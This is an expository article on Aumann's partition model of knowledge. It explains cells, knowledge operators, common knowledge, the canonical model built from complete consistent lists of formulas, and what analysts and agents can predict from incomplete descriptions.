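# Aumann's partition model of knowledge: what a state of the world must be, and what can be predicted from it

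## How does the partition model represent what a person knows?

The partition model of knowledge is a mathematical description of what people know, both about the world and about one another's knowledge. It starts from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For each person, the model sorts the possibilities into groups. The person can tell which group contains the true possibility, but not which member of the group it is. A person knows a fact when it holds in every member of that group. Game theorists and economists use the model to work out what follows when people have different information, such as whether two well-informed traders would ever take opposite sides of a bet. Logicians and computer scientists use closely related models.

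Most economists learn the model through Robert Aumann's work, but the ideas behind it are older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the formal study of knowledge began with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds. Hintikka wrote that attributing an attitude such as knowledge to a person means making "a division of all possible worlds" into those that fit the attitude and those that do not (quoted in the Encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*).

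A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This idea has a separate history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces the first mathematical treatment to a 1967 report by Morris Friedell and the first full philosophical one to David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis was writing about what people have reason to believe. Vromen (2023) points out in *Reasoning with reasons* that Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because nothing guarantees that what he had defined is knowledge, or even true.

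Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, reached the notion of common knowledge independently and combined it with partitions and probabilities. He proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities are equal. Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology I*, asked what justifies taking the possibilities and the groups as given.

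### States, events and cells

A state of the world, or state, is a full description of how things might be, though how much it must cover depends on the use. In the lecture notes *Knowledge and Equilibrium*, Levin (2006) observes that a state in ordinary decision theory covers only the contingencies that matter for one decision, while in game theory it may cover everything, including what each person knows and does. Aumann's 1999 paper specifies exactly what a state contains by building each one from a list of formulas. For showing how the model works, however, a state can be just a number.

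Suppose someone rolls a die behind a screen. There are six states, 1 to 6, one for each face. An event is a set of states, and it occurs when the true state is in the set. For example, E = {1, 2, 3} is the event that the die shows three or less. Because events are sets, we can express logic in terms of sets. If F is another event, "E and F" is the overlap of the two sets, E ∩ F. "Not E" is the set of all states outside E, written ¬E. E entails F when every state in E is also in F, written E ⊆ F.

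Ann and Bob cannot see the die, but each of them gets a private hint. Ann's hint tells her whether the number is in the low pair (1 or 2), the middle pair (3 or 4) or the high pair (5 or 6). Bob's hint is one of four: "one", "two or three", "four", "five or six". Each of them also knows how the other's hints work. The hints divide the states as follows:

- Ann: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}
- Bob: {1}, {2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6}

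A cell is a set of states that a person cannot tell apart, and a person's cells together make up their information partition. At state 3, Ann's cell is {3, 4} and Bob's is {2, 3}. Neither is better informed in every respect, because only Ann can tell 2 from 3 and only Bob can tell 3 from 4.

The cells never overlap because two states go into the same cell when the person has the same information in both. Every state matches itself in this way, matching works in both directions, and two states that match a third also match each other. Any relation with these properties divides a set into separate groups. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, makes the general point that cells result whenever a person's information determines what they consider possible.

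### The rule for knowing

In the partition model, a person knows an event at a state when their entire cell at that state lies inside the event. If any state in the cell falls outside the event, the person cannot rule out that the event did not occur, and therefore does not know it.

The knowledge operator K packages this rule. It takes an event E and returns the event K(E), the set of all states at which the person knows E. For the event that the die shows three or less:

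- K_Ann(E) = {1, 2}. Her low cell lies inside E. Her middle cell {3, 4} does not, because of state 4.
- K_Bob(E) = {1, 2, 3}. His cells {1} and {2, 3} both lie inside E.

At state 3, E holds and Bob knows it, but Ann does not. She does know the weaker fact that the die shows four or less, and she also knows that it shows three or more.

### Three properties of the knowledge operator

Any operator that comes from a partition in this way has three properties, and they are enough to define the whole notion.

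- **Truth:** K(E) ⊆ E. Whatever a person knows is the case. This holds because the true state always lies in the person's own cell.
- **Monotonicity:** if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F). Knowledge passes from an event to whatever the event entails. A cell that lies inside E also lies inside any larger set F.
- **Negative introspection:** ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)). Whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it. A person's cell is the same at every state in the cell, so if it sticks out of E at one of those states it sticks out at all of them.

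The truth property, that a person can know only what is true, separates knowledge from belief. Levin calls this property fairly strong, but it fits the ordinary use of the word "know", since nobody knows that the die shows three or less when it shows four. Monotonicity, the property that a person who knows an event also knows every event it implies, seems harmless with six states but much less so when the events are theorems of mathematics.

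Negative introspection is unlike the other properties, and a two-state example from Levin, illustrated here with a smoke alarm, shows how it can fail. In the state "fire" the alarm sounds, and the person considers only "fire" possible. In the state "no fire" the alarm is silent, and the person, who has not thought about the matter, considers both states possible. The two sets, {fire} and {fire, no fire}, overlap, so they do not form a partition. In the silent state the person does not know that there is a fire. The event that they lack this knowledge is {no fire}, and to know that event they would have to consider only "no fire" possible. They also consider "fire" possible, so they do not know that they do not know. A more reflective person would reason that a fire would have set off the alarm, so the silence means there is no fire. Anyone who always draws such inferences from their own ignorance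 ends up with sets that do not overlap.

People in the model also know what they know. This does not need to be a fourth assumption, because truth and negative introspection imply it. To derive it, let U be the event that the person does not know E, so U = ¬K(E).

1. By negative introspection U ⊆ K(U), and by truth K(U) ⊆ U. So K(U) = U. Not knowing E, and knowing that one does not know it, are one and the same event.
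2. Since K(U) = U, the complements are equal too: ¬K(U) = ¬U = K(E).
3. Apply negative introspection to U itself: ¬K(U) ⊆ K(¬K(U)).
4. Step 2 allows K(E) to replace ¬K(U) on both sides, which gives K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)).

So whoever knows E knows that they know it. The argument does not use monotonicity. It is slightly surprising that a person who always knows when they don't know something must also always know when they do. The converse fails, since the person with the smoke alarm always knows what they know but does not always know what they don't know.

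Two of the five properties Levin lists follow from the other three. One is positive introspection, which was just derived. The other is that a person always knows the event Ω, the set of all states. By truth, nobody ever knows the impossible event, so the event "not knowing the impossible event" obtains at every state, which makes it Ω. By negative introspection, the person knows this event at every state. Levin's list also includes the property that a person knows both E and F exactly when they know "E and F". This holds because a cell lies inside both sets exactly when it lies inside their overlap.

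### Five forms of one thing

A partition records what a person can tell apart, and four other devices in the literature record the same information.

- A knowledge function gives each state a label for what the person has learned there. Ann's labels are "low", "middle" and "high".
- An information function gives each state the set of states with the same label, so that state 2 goes to {1, 2}.
- The information partition is the collection of those sets.
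- The knowledge operator K turns each event into the event that the person knows it.
- The field of known events collects every event that the person knows whenever it obtains. These are the unions of the person's cells, counting the empty set. Ann, with three cells, has eight of them, and Bob, with four, has sixteen.

You can easily derive each of these from any other. For example, K(E) is the largest event in the person's field that is contained in E, and two states share a cell when every event in the field contains both or neither. Levin credits Michael Bacharach with proving in 1985 that an operator K with the listed properties always comes from some partition. The idea is to take the family of events with K(X) = X. This family contains the complements of its events, as step 1 above shows for U, and their unions, by monotonicity. Its smallest non-empty events are the cells.

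### Knowing what another person knows

Since K(E) is itself an event, Ann's or Bob's operator can be applied to it without any new rule. K_Ann(K_Bob(E)) is the event that Ann knows that Bob knows that the die shows three or less. At state 1, Ann's cell is {1, 2}, which lies inside K_Bob(E) = {1, 2, 3}, so she knows that Bob knows E. Bob's cell is {1}, which lies inside K_Ann(E) = {1, 2}, so he knows that Ann knows E.

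At state 2, Ann and Bob both still know E, but Bob cannot tell whether Ann knows it, because his cell is {2, 3} and she does not know E at state 3.

Write M(E) for the event that everyone knows E, here K_Ann(E) ∩ K_Bob(E). This is mutual knowledge at level one. Level two is M(M(E)), the event that everyone knows that everyone knows E, and so on upward. For the die:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
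|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E obtains | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ann knows E | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Bob knows E | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Level one: both know E | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Level two: both know level one | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Level three: both know level two | no | no | no | no | no | no |

At state 1, E is mutual knowledge to level two and no further, because Ann does not know that Bob knows that she knows E. She cannot exclude state 2. At state 2, Bob could not exclude state 3, and at state 3, Ann could not exclude state 4, where E is false. Bob, however, does know at state 1 that Ann knows that he knows E.

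When the die shows one, the chain passes through states 3 and 4, which Ann and Bob have both ruled out. The model still needs these states to get level three right. *A Model for Knowledge* makes the same point with cards. Two players each draw one card from a deck of three, A, B and C, and the third card stays face down. If player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B, player 1 knows that the deal "B to player 1, C to player 2" did not happen. But player 1 also knows that player 2 might hold C, and a player 2 with C would consider that deal possible. Any model of what player 1 knows about player 2 therefore has to include it.

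### Common knowledge

An event is common knowledge at a state when it is mutual knowledge at every level. Taken literally, this definition requires infinitely many checks. In the die example, mutual knowledge fails at an early level. But if an event is common knowledge, checking finitely many levels cannot establish that without some further argument.

Partitions give a quick way to find the states that can turn up somewhere in a chain of the form "for all Ann knows, for all Bob knows, for all Ann knows…". Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures the states written out in two rows, one divided into Ann's cells and the other into Bob's, with an ant on the true state. The ant may walk anywhere within a cell, and it may jump between the rows as long as it stays on the same state. The states it can reach are the ones that can turn up in such a chain.

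Ann's cell {1, 2} links state 1 to 2, Bob's cell {2, 3} links 2 to 3, and Ann's cell {3, 4} links 3 to 4. The chain ends there because Bob's cell at 4 is {4} alone. State 5 is linked only to 6. So the common-knowledge cells are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Game theorists call this coarser partition the meet of Ann's and Bob's partitions. An event is common knowledge at a state when it contains the whole common-knowledge cell there. E = {1, 2, 3} contains neither cell, so it is not common knowledge at any state. "Four or less" is common knowledge at states 1 to 4. At states 5 and 6 it is common knowledge that E is false.

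Why does the shortcut agree with the infinite list of levels? The link is the notion of a self-evident event, an event that everyone knows whenever it obtains. In symbols, F is self-evident when F ⊆ M(F). Such an event never cuts through anybody's cell, so an ant inside it cannot get out, and the self-evident events are exactly the unions of common-knowledge cells (together with the empty event, which never obtains). The claim to prove is that *an event E is common knowledge at a state exactly when some self-evident event inside E obtains there.*

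Suppose first that a self-evident event F lies inside E and obtains. Whenever F obtains, everyone knows F, and since F entails E, everyone also knows E by monotonicity. So F lies inside M(E), the event that everyone knows E. The same argument applied to M(E) shows that F lies inside M(M(E)), and so on for every further level. Since F obtains, every level obtains, so E is common knowledge.

For the converse, suppose that E is common knowledge at the true state, and let C be the set of all states at which E is common knowledge. C contains the true state, and it lies inside E because whatever is known is true. To show that C is self-evident, take any state in C and any person. Everyone knows E at this state, so the person's cell lies inside E. Everyone also knows M(E) there, so the cell lies inside M(E), and likewise for each further level. C is the intersection of these levels, so the cell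 lies inside C and the person knows C. Since the state and person were arbitrary, everyone knows C wherever it obtains, so C is self-evident.

Levin proves the second half differently, for a finite set of states. Because what a person knows must be true, each level lies inside the one before. With finitely many states, the levels must eventually stop shrinking, and the level where they stop is a self-evident event. For the die, the levels go from {1, 2} to {1} to the empty event, which cannot obtain.

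The theorem also explains how people come to have common knowledge when something happens that nobody can miss, without reasoning through infinitely many levels. Suppose a third person looks behind the screen and tells Ann and Bob together that the die shows three or less, and would have told them if it showed more. Ann can now tell 3 from 4, so her cells become {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, while Bob's do not change. Steps within Ann's and Bob's cells can no longer lead from state 1 past 3, and E = {1, 2, 3} has become self-evident. At state 1, both already knew E and knew that both knew it, but the announcement added every level from the third upward.

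These upper levels can change what people do. In an old puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets at a barbecue, some of the diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. If there are two messy diners, each sees the other's face, so each already knew what the cook announced, but neither knew that the other knew it. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other were the only messy one, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped their own at the first ring. Each concludes that their own face must be messy too, which neither could have worked out without the announcement, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

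### Prior and posterior

In this model a person either knows an event or does not, and probabilities represent the degrees of belief in between. A person's prior is the probability they give to each state before any hint arrives, and their posterior is the probability they hold after conditioning on the cell they are in. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for E in a cell is the prior probability of the states that are in both E and the cell, divided by the prior probability of the cell. Liang assumes that every cell has positive prior probability, so the division is defined. With a fair die, Ann's posterior for E is 1 in her low cell, 1/2 in the middle cell and 0 in the high one. Bob's is 1 at states 1, 2 and 3, and 0 at the rest. A posterior is the same throughout a cell, so "Ann's posterior for E is 1/2" is itself an event, {3, 4}. At state 3 Bob does not know this event, since for all he knows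 the state is 2 and Ann is certain of E. At state 4 he does know it, and he also knows that E is false. Ann cannot tell there whether Bob's posterior is 1 or 0, so his posterior is not common knowledge. By Aumann's 1976 theorem the two posteriors could not both be common knowledge at state 4, because Ann and Bob share a prior and their posteriors there, 1/2 and 0, are different.

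## What must a list of statements satisfy to count as a state of the world?

In the die example, the states were the numbers 1 to 6, and the rules of the hints determined the cells. The number 3 does not include the fact that Bob knows the die shows three or less while Ann does not. This does no harm with a die, but in a market or a negotiation it is much less clear what the states are, where they come from, and what puts two of them in the same cell.

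A state of the world must specify what people know as well as facts such as who arrives on time. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a job interview for which Alice will be on time and Bob will be late. Bob has left a message asking a friend, Carol, to warn Alice that he will be late, but Carol does not hear it in time. For all Bob knows, Alice has been warned. Modelling his uncertainty requires two states with the same arrivals, one in which Alice knows that Bob will be late and one in which she does not.

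Aumann's 1976 paper dealt with the matter in a few lines. A full description of a state includes how each person gets their information, so the partitions come with the states. The lecture notes that Aumann circulated in 1989, and revised into the 1999 paper, took the worry more seriously. Heifetz (1999), in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, quotes the relevant passage. If people can be uncertain about one another's partitions, a second model has to sit on top of the first to describe that uncertainty, then a third on top of the second, and so on. Aumann's remedy was to construct the states and the partitions explicitly. (Heifetz disputes that this settles what people know about the partitions.)

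The construction identifies a state with the list of all sentences that hold there. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (Devereaux and Koppl, 2024) quotes Aumann crediting Dov Samet with this "simple but ingenious and fundamental idea". The list must describe exactly one way things could be. It can't contain both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", nor can it consist only of "it is raining", because that fits many different situations.

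### The formal language

Aumann's language starts from an alphabet of letters x, y, z and so on, each standing for a plain fact such as "the die shows three or less". The letters are formulas, and if f and g are formulas, then so are "f or g", written f ∨ g, "not f", written ¬f, and "i knows that f", written kᵢf, for each person i. The small k applies to formulas, unlike the operator K of the partition model, which turns one event into another. "If f then g", written f ⇒ g, is shorthand for (¬f) ∨ g.

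Formulas can be nested to any depth but always have finite length. So no single formula in this language can express common knowledge, although an infinite list of formulas can.

Some formulas hold whatever the world is like, and Aumann generates these from axioms. Any standard set of axioms for "not" and "or" will do, one of them being f ⇒ (f ∨ g). Three more concern knowledge:

- kᵢf ⇒ f. This is the truth property.
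- kᵢ(f ⇒ g) ⇒ (kᵢf ⇒ kᵢg). A person who knows an implication and knows its first half knows its second half.
- ¬kᵢf ⇒ kᵢ¬kᵢf. This is negative introspection.

Two rules produce further formulas. Modus ponens leads from f and f ⇒ g to g, and the knowledge rule leads from f to kᵢf, for any person i. Aumann calls every formula derivable from the axioms by these rules a tautology. This is wider than the usual sense of the word, since it includes "if Ann knows x, then x". Logicians call the system S5.

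For example, the following steps derive the tautology that if Ann knows x, she knows x ∨ y. This is an instance of the monotonicity of K.

1. x ⇒ (x ∨ y) is an axiom.
2. The knowledge rule turns it into k_Ann(x ⇒ (x ∨ y)).
3. The second knowledge axiom gives k_Ann(x ⇒ (x ∨ y)) ⇒ (k_Ann x ⇒ k_Ann(x ∨ y)).
4. Modus ponens, applied to lines 2 and 3, gives k_Ann x ⇒ k_Ann(x ∨ y).

By the knowledge rule, Ann knows f if f is a tautology. The rule doesn't apply to an f that merely happens to be true, because then everyone would know everything that is true. *Completeness and Complexity*, the next chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, likewise notes that the rule leads from f to kᵢf, but f ⇒ kᵢf is not in general provable. So when we work out what follows from a list of statements that merely happen to be true, we may use all the tautologies and modus ponens, but we may not apply the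 knowledge rule to the list.

### Closed, coherent, complete, consistent

A list is any set of formulas, finite or infinite. Aumann's account relies on four properties that a list may have.

- A list is closed if it contains whatever follows by modus ponens from its members.
- It is coherent if it never contains both a formula and its negation.
- It is complete if, for every formula, it contains the formula or its negation.
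- It is consistent if no contradiction follows by modus ponens from its members together with the tautologies.

You can check whether a list is coherent by looking for a formula and its negation, but whether it is consistent depends on everything that follows from the list. For example, let x be "the die shows three or less" and y be "the die does not show six". The list {x, x ⇒ y, ¬y} is coherent because no formula in it is the negation of another. But it is inconsistent because x and x ⇒ y imply y, which contradicts ¬y.

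The list {x} is consistent but far from complete. It contains neither y nor ¬y, and neither "Ann knows x" nor its negation.

A list can be coherent and complete without being consistent. Suppose we decide arbitrarily whether to include each formula that does not begin with "not", and then include ¬f exactly when f is left out. The resulting list is always coherent and complete. But if we include x and leave out x ∨ y, the list contains both x and ¬(x ∨ y), which contradict each other because x ⇒ (x ∨ y) is a tautology.

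Aumann defines a state as a list that is closed, coherent and complete, and that contains every tautology. No condition here is superfluous, because for each of them there is a list that fails it and meets the others:

| List | Closed | Coherent | Complete | Contains all tautologies | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tautologies | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Every formula of the language | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
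| From the recipe: all tautologies, x and y in, x ∨ y out | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| From the recipe: x and y in, every "or" formula out | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

An implication is shorthand for an "or" formula, so the list in the last row contains no implications. That list is trivially closed under modus ponens because there is nothing to apply the rule to.

Aumann also shows that the definition has a much shorter equivalent: *a list is a state exactly when it is complete and consistent.*

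Every state is consistent. Suppose a contradiction could be derived from one. Every tautology used in the derivation is already in the list, and every application of modus ponens gives another member, because the list is closed. The list would then contain both a statement and its negation, but a state must be coherent, so this is impossible.

Conversely, suppose a list is complete and consistent. It is coherent, because a formula and its negation contradict each other. It contains every tautology t, because otherwise completeness would put ¬t in the list and make it inconsistent. It is also closed, because if it contained f and f ⇒ g but not g, completeness would put ¬g in the list, and ¬g contradicts f and f ⇒ g together.

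To count as a state of the world, a list of statements must be consistent and complete. Consistency is a minimal requirement, but completeness is demanding because the list must include every formula or its negation, even formulas about what Ann knows about what Bob knows about Ann. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) drops completeness and uses partial specifications of the world.

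### Why every consistent list belongs to some state

Every consistent list of statements can be extended to a state, so every consistent description fits at least one state even though states must be complete. The proof is standard in logic, and *Completeness and Complexity* gives it for lists in general.

The language has only countably many formulas, so we can number them f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Starting with a consistent list L, we go through the formulas in order and add each one if the enlarged list is still consistent. Let L* be the list of all formulas that are in L or are added at some step.

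L* is consistent. Any derivation of a contradiction from L* would have finitely many lines, so it would use finitely many members of L*. All of these were already in the list after some finite number of steps, and the list was consistent after every step.

L* is also complete. Suppose that for some formula f, neither f nor ¬f is in L*. Then adding either one, when we considered it, would have led to a contradiction with the formulas already in the list. If adding f to a list leads to a contradiction, then ¬f follows from the list. (This step would fail if we could apply the knowledge rule to members of the list.) Likewise, if adding ¬f leads to a contradiction, then f follows. So both f and ¬f follow from L*, which contradicts the consistency we just established.

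The result depends on the order of the formulas. Starting from {x}, the procedure ends in a state where Ann knows x if "Ann knows x" comes up before anything that conflicts with it, and in a state where she does not if "Ann does not know x" comes up first. Both states are legitimate, since {x} does not determine whether Ann knows x.

One consequence is that any formula belonging to every state is a tautology, and so can be derived from the axioms. If a formula f is not a tautology, then {¬f} is consistent, so some state contains ¬f and therefore not f.

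### The canonical model

The canonical model is the set of all these states, together with a partition for each person. Two states are in the same cell of Ann's partition when they contain the same formulas beginning with "Ann knows that". The contents of the states therefore determine the partitions.

Ann now has two kinds of knowledge, and they had better agree. The formula k_Ann f is either in a state or not, and the partition gives its own verdict by whether f is in every state of her cell. If k_Ann f is in a state, it is in every state of the cell, and by the first knowledge axiom so is f. For the converse, suppose that k_Ann f is not in the state. The cell must then contain a state with ¬f, and the extension proof supplies one:

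1. Collect everything Ann knows at the state, that is, every g for which k_Ann g is in it, and add ¬f.
2. This list is consistent. Otherwise f would follow from finitely many things Ann knows, and "if all of these, then f" would be a tautology. Ann would know that tautology by the knowledge rule, and so by the second knowledge axiom she would know f.
3. Extend the list to a state. It contains ¬f and everything Ann knows, and because she also knows what she knows and what she does not know, it lies in her cell.

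Any ordinary partition model translates into this one. Let x be "the die shows three or less", and suppose we list, for each face of the die, every formula in x that holds there. The six faces give only five lists. At 5 and at 6 it is common knowledge that x is false, so the same formulas hold at both. Two faces count as different states only if some formula in the language holds at one and not at the other, so keeping 5 and 6 apart requires another letter, such as "the die shows six".

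### Samet's looser definition

Nine years before Aumann's paper, Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, also defined states by what is true in them, but required much less of them. Samet starts from a countable set of propositions rather than from a language. Each proposition φ has a negation and, for each person i, a proposition Kᵢφ, read as "i knows φ". A state assigns true or false to every proposition, and the only requirement is that exactly one of φ and its negation is true.

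Samet's states are by definition coherent and complete in the senses above, but they need not be closed. If "x or y" is among the propositions, an assignment that makes x and y true and "x or y" false counts as a state, as in the recipe above. People in these states need not know the tautologies either, and Samet remarks that "the whole theory is indifferent to logic". Truth and the two introspection properties of knowledge are separate conditions that a state may or may not meet, so one can study the states that meet all three or only some. The states that meet all three fall into partitions, even though the people in them need not be able to reason.

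Samet also differs from Aumann in allowing "Ann knows x" and "Bob knows x" to be the same proposition. In Aumann's language they are different strings of symbols and so always different formulas. Suppose the newspaper is the only source of information, so that for everybody, knowing φ is the proposition "φ is in the newspaper". Then as soon as everyone knows φ, it is common knowledge, and the higher levels of knowledge don't have to be established one by one.

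Samet also noticed that if a state includes what people know, it changes when they learn something. When Ann learns φ, she even loses some knowledge, since she used to know that she did not know φ and now she doesn't. In the die example, the announcement split one of Ann's cells, but with full descriptions the cells can't change, because they depend on fixed relations between the states. Samet's solution is to require that people do not forget and to date their knowledge, with a separate "i knows at time t" for every t, so that a state describes a whole history.

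### How many states are there?

With one person and one letter there are four:

- x holds and Ann knows it.
- x holds and Ann does not know whether it does.
- x does not hold and Ann does not know whether it does.
- x does not hold and Ann knows that it doesn't.

Each state is an infinite list of statements, but these descriptions determine the rest of the list, because "Ann knows that she knows x" holds exactly when "Ann knows x" does, and so on. Ann knows the same things in the two middle states, so they share a cell. Each of the other two states is a cell of its own.

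With n letters, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of facts. Ann's knowledge amounts to the set of combinations she considers possible. The true one must be in the set, and each of the other 2ⁿ − 1 may be in or out, so there are 2ⁿ × 2^(2ⁿ − 1) states. This number is always finite, but it grows quickly, from 32 for two letters to 1,024 for three and 524,288 for four.

With a second person, the number of states becomes infinite, even if there is only one letter. Aumann proved in the 1989 notes that there are as many states as real numbers, a size called the continuum. There can't be more, because there are only countably many formulas and each is either in a state or not. The hard part is showing that there are at least that many.

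Suppose you build a list by starting with x, then deciding whether Ann knows it, then whether Bob knows what you have just decided, then whether Ann knows that, and so on forever. These yes-or-no choices are not free, as Hart, Heifetz and Samet (1996) show in *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces* with a story about Adam, Eve and a phone call from Godot. If they were free, they would give a continuum of lists.

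Adam is at home alone and takes the call. He leaves Eve a message about it, which she has not heard. So Eve does not know that Adam knows about the call, and Adam does not know that she doesn't, since for all he knows she has played the message. The list is consistent so far. But suppose a third person tells Eve that Adam does not know that she doesn't know. Eve can reason that if Adam had not taken the call, he would be certain that she could not know he had. He is not certain, so he took the call. She now knows that Adam knows, which contradicts the earlier entry that she does not. Hart and colleagues could not determine whether the consistent lists of this type form a continuum.

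Hart and colleagues solve this by replacing "knows that" with "knows whether". Ann knows whether x if she knows x or knows ¬x. This leaves open whether x holds, and chains of "knows whether" never restrict one another. A state can therefore be represented by two infinite sequences of zeros and ones, a₀a₁a₂… for Ann and b₀b₁b₂… for Bob, with a₀ = b₀. The shared first digit is 1 if x holds. Each later digit is 1 if that person knows the previous digit of the other's sequence, so a₁ is 1 if Ann knows whether x, and a₂ is 1 if Ann knows whether Bob knows whether x.

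Two states are in the same cell for Ann when all her digits from a₁ on agree, and Bob's digits agree wherever her digits mark them as known to her. These cells give the digits their intended meaning. If a₂ is 1, then b₁ is the same throughout Ann's cell, so she knows whether it is 1. If a₂ is 0, the state that differs from the true one only in b₁ is also in Ann's cell, so she does not know whether b₁ is 1. The same argument works for every digit of both sequences. So any choice of digits gives a genuine state, any two choices differ in some formula, and there are as many choices as real numbers.

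*Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (2014) also finds a finite number of states for one person and a continuum for two or more, in models where people hold probabilities about the facts and about one another's probabilities.

A name is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many names. Two people and a single fact already give uncountably many states, so almost every state has no name in any language. Hart and colleagues conclude that the claim that people "know the model" needs care, because it cannot mean that they can talk about each of its states.

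## What does each property contribute to prediction?

A state settles every question that the language can express, so someone who knew the true state would have nothing left to predict. A person who does not know which state is true can rule out every state that conflicts with what they do know, and predict whatever holds at all the remaining states.

An analyst reasons from outside the situation, starting from a description such as "Ann knows that the die shows three or less" and working out what else must hold. Ann reasons from inside it, starting from what she knows and working out other things, including what Bob knows. It is easy to confuse the two and credit Ann with a conclusion that only the analyst can reach.

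### Predicting from outside and from inside

A formula follows from a description if it can be derived from the description and the tautologies by modus ponens. Artemov (2022), in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, considers a description with a single formula, here "Ann knows x". The formula x follows by the truth property. "Ann knows that she knows x" also follows. Neither "Bob knows x" nor "Bob does not know x" follows, because the description does not settle whether Bob knows x.

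Ann predicts in the same way, except that her description is the list of everything she knows. She knows every tautology and whatever her knowledge implies, so she knows exactly what an analyst with her information would conclude.

An analyst whose information differs from the agents' may conclude more than they can. For example, from the description "x holds and Ann does not know x", the analyst concludes x, but attributing this conclusion to Ann would contradict the description. Artemov proves that an analyst may attribute every conclusion to everyone exactly when the description implies that it is itself common knowledge.

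This condition is sufficient because everyone knows every line of a derivation. A line may be a tautology, which everyone knows, or a member of the description, which everyone knows by the condition. Otherwise it follows from two earlier lines by modus ponens, and anyone who knows those two lines knows this one as well. So everyone knows the conclusion. The condition is also necessary, because if we can infer from any conclusion that everyone knows it, repeating that inference makes each member of the description common knowledge.

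### One state is enough to refute a prediction

A list of formulas is consistent exactly when all its members hold together at some state of some model. If they hold together at a state, everything that follows from them holds there too, because tautologies hold at every state of a partition model and modus ponens preserves truth. No contradiction holds at any state, so none can follow from the list. Conversely, every consistent list can be extended to a state of the canonical model, where all its members hold.

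A prediction f follows from a description exactly when the description together with ¬f is inconsistent, meaning that no state of any model satisfies both. An analyst can therefore show that f follows by deriving it from the description, or that it doesn't follow by finding one state where the description holds and f is false.

For example, let x be "the die shows three or less". The description "Ann knows x and Bob knows x" is true at states 1 and 2, but Bob knows that Ann knows x at state 1 and not at state 2. So we can't tell from the description whether Bob knows that Ann knows x.

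An analyst who looks at only one state or one model can easily mistake one of its features for a consequence of the situation's description. Artemov complains that logicians and game theorists routinely pick one natural-looking model and treat it as the situation. Suppose a coin lies heads up, and Alice knows this but Bob does not. Students usually draw two states, heads and tails, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. In this model, Bob knows that Alice knows which way the coin lies, but the description also allows Bob to think that Alice has not looked.

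A single state can replace a description without error only if, for every formula f, either f or ¬f follows from the description. If neither follows, the description is consistent with both, so it can be extended to a state where f holds and to another where ¬f holds. Either state gives an answer about f that does not follow from the description. Artemov argues that most descriptions are incomplete in this way, and suggests that single models usually give correct answers anyway because people avoid using features of the model that the description does not support. His only evidence for this suggestion is a comparison with geometry, where students learn not to rely on accidental features of a drawing.

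So an incomplete description can still support firm predictions, even though states themselves have to be complete. Artemov's example is a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each may end the game or pass. Alice has the first and third turns and Bob has the second. At the last turn, Alice does better by ending the game than by passing. At the earlier turns, passing is risky because the player does worse if the other then ends the game. Both players are cautious and pass only if they know the other will pass too.

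- At the third turn, Alice ends the game.
- At the second turn, Bob cannot know that Alice will pass, because she won't, and nobody can know something false. So he ends the game.
- At the first turn, Alice cannot know that Bob will pass, for the same reason. So she ends the game at once.

This description leaves open what each player knows about the other's reasoning, so many models fit it. Alice ends the game at the first turn in all of them. The argument uses only one property of knowledge, that whatever a player knows is true.

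### Where the cells come from

In the canonical model, two states are in the same cell for Ann when she knows the same formulas at both. But to predict, Ann rules out states that conflict with what she knows, which suggests a different relation between states. Say that a state v *fits* a state w for Ann if v contains every formula she knows at w. The states that fit w are the ones Ann cannot rule out at w.

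This definition alone does not guarantee that the fitting states form cells, since v might fit w without w fitting v. Samet proved in 1990 that they do form cells if knowledge has the truth property and both introspection properties. In that case, v fits w exactly when Ann knows the same formulas at both. Aumann's *Interactive epistemology I* contains a version of this result.

Suppose first that Ann knows the same formulas at v and w. Then she also knows at v whatever she knows at w, and by truth it holds at v. So v fits w.

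For the converse, suppose that v fits w. If Ann knows f at w, then by positive introspection she knows at w that she knows f. Since v fits w, "Ann knows f" is in v. If Ann does not know f at w, the argument takes four steps:

1. "Ann knows f" is not in w, so by **completeness** "Ann does not know f" is in w.
2. By **negative introspection**, "Ann knows that she does not know f" is in w.
3. Because v fits w, "Ann does not know f" is in v.
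4. By **coherence**, "Ann knows f" is not in v.

So Ann knows the same formulas at v and w, and the cells cannot overlap.

If we admit incomplete or incoherent lists, one list can fit another that does not fit it. The list of all tautologies is coherent but incomplete, and Ann knows only tautologies there. Every state therefore fits it, but it does not fit any state at which Ann knows x. The argument breaks at step 1, because the list contains neither "Ann knows x" nor its negation. The list of all formulas is complete but incoherent. It fits every state, but no state fits it, because Ann "knows" both x and ¬x there, and the argument breaks at step 4.

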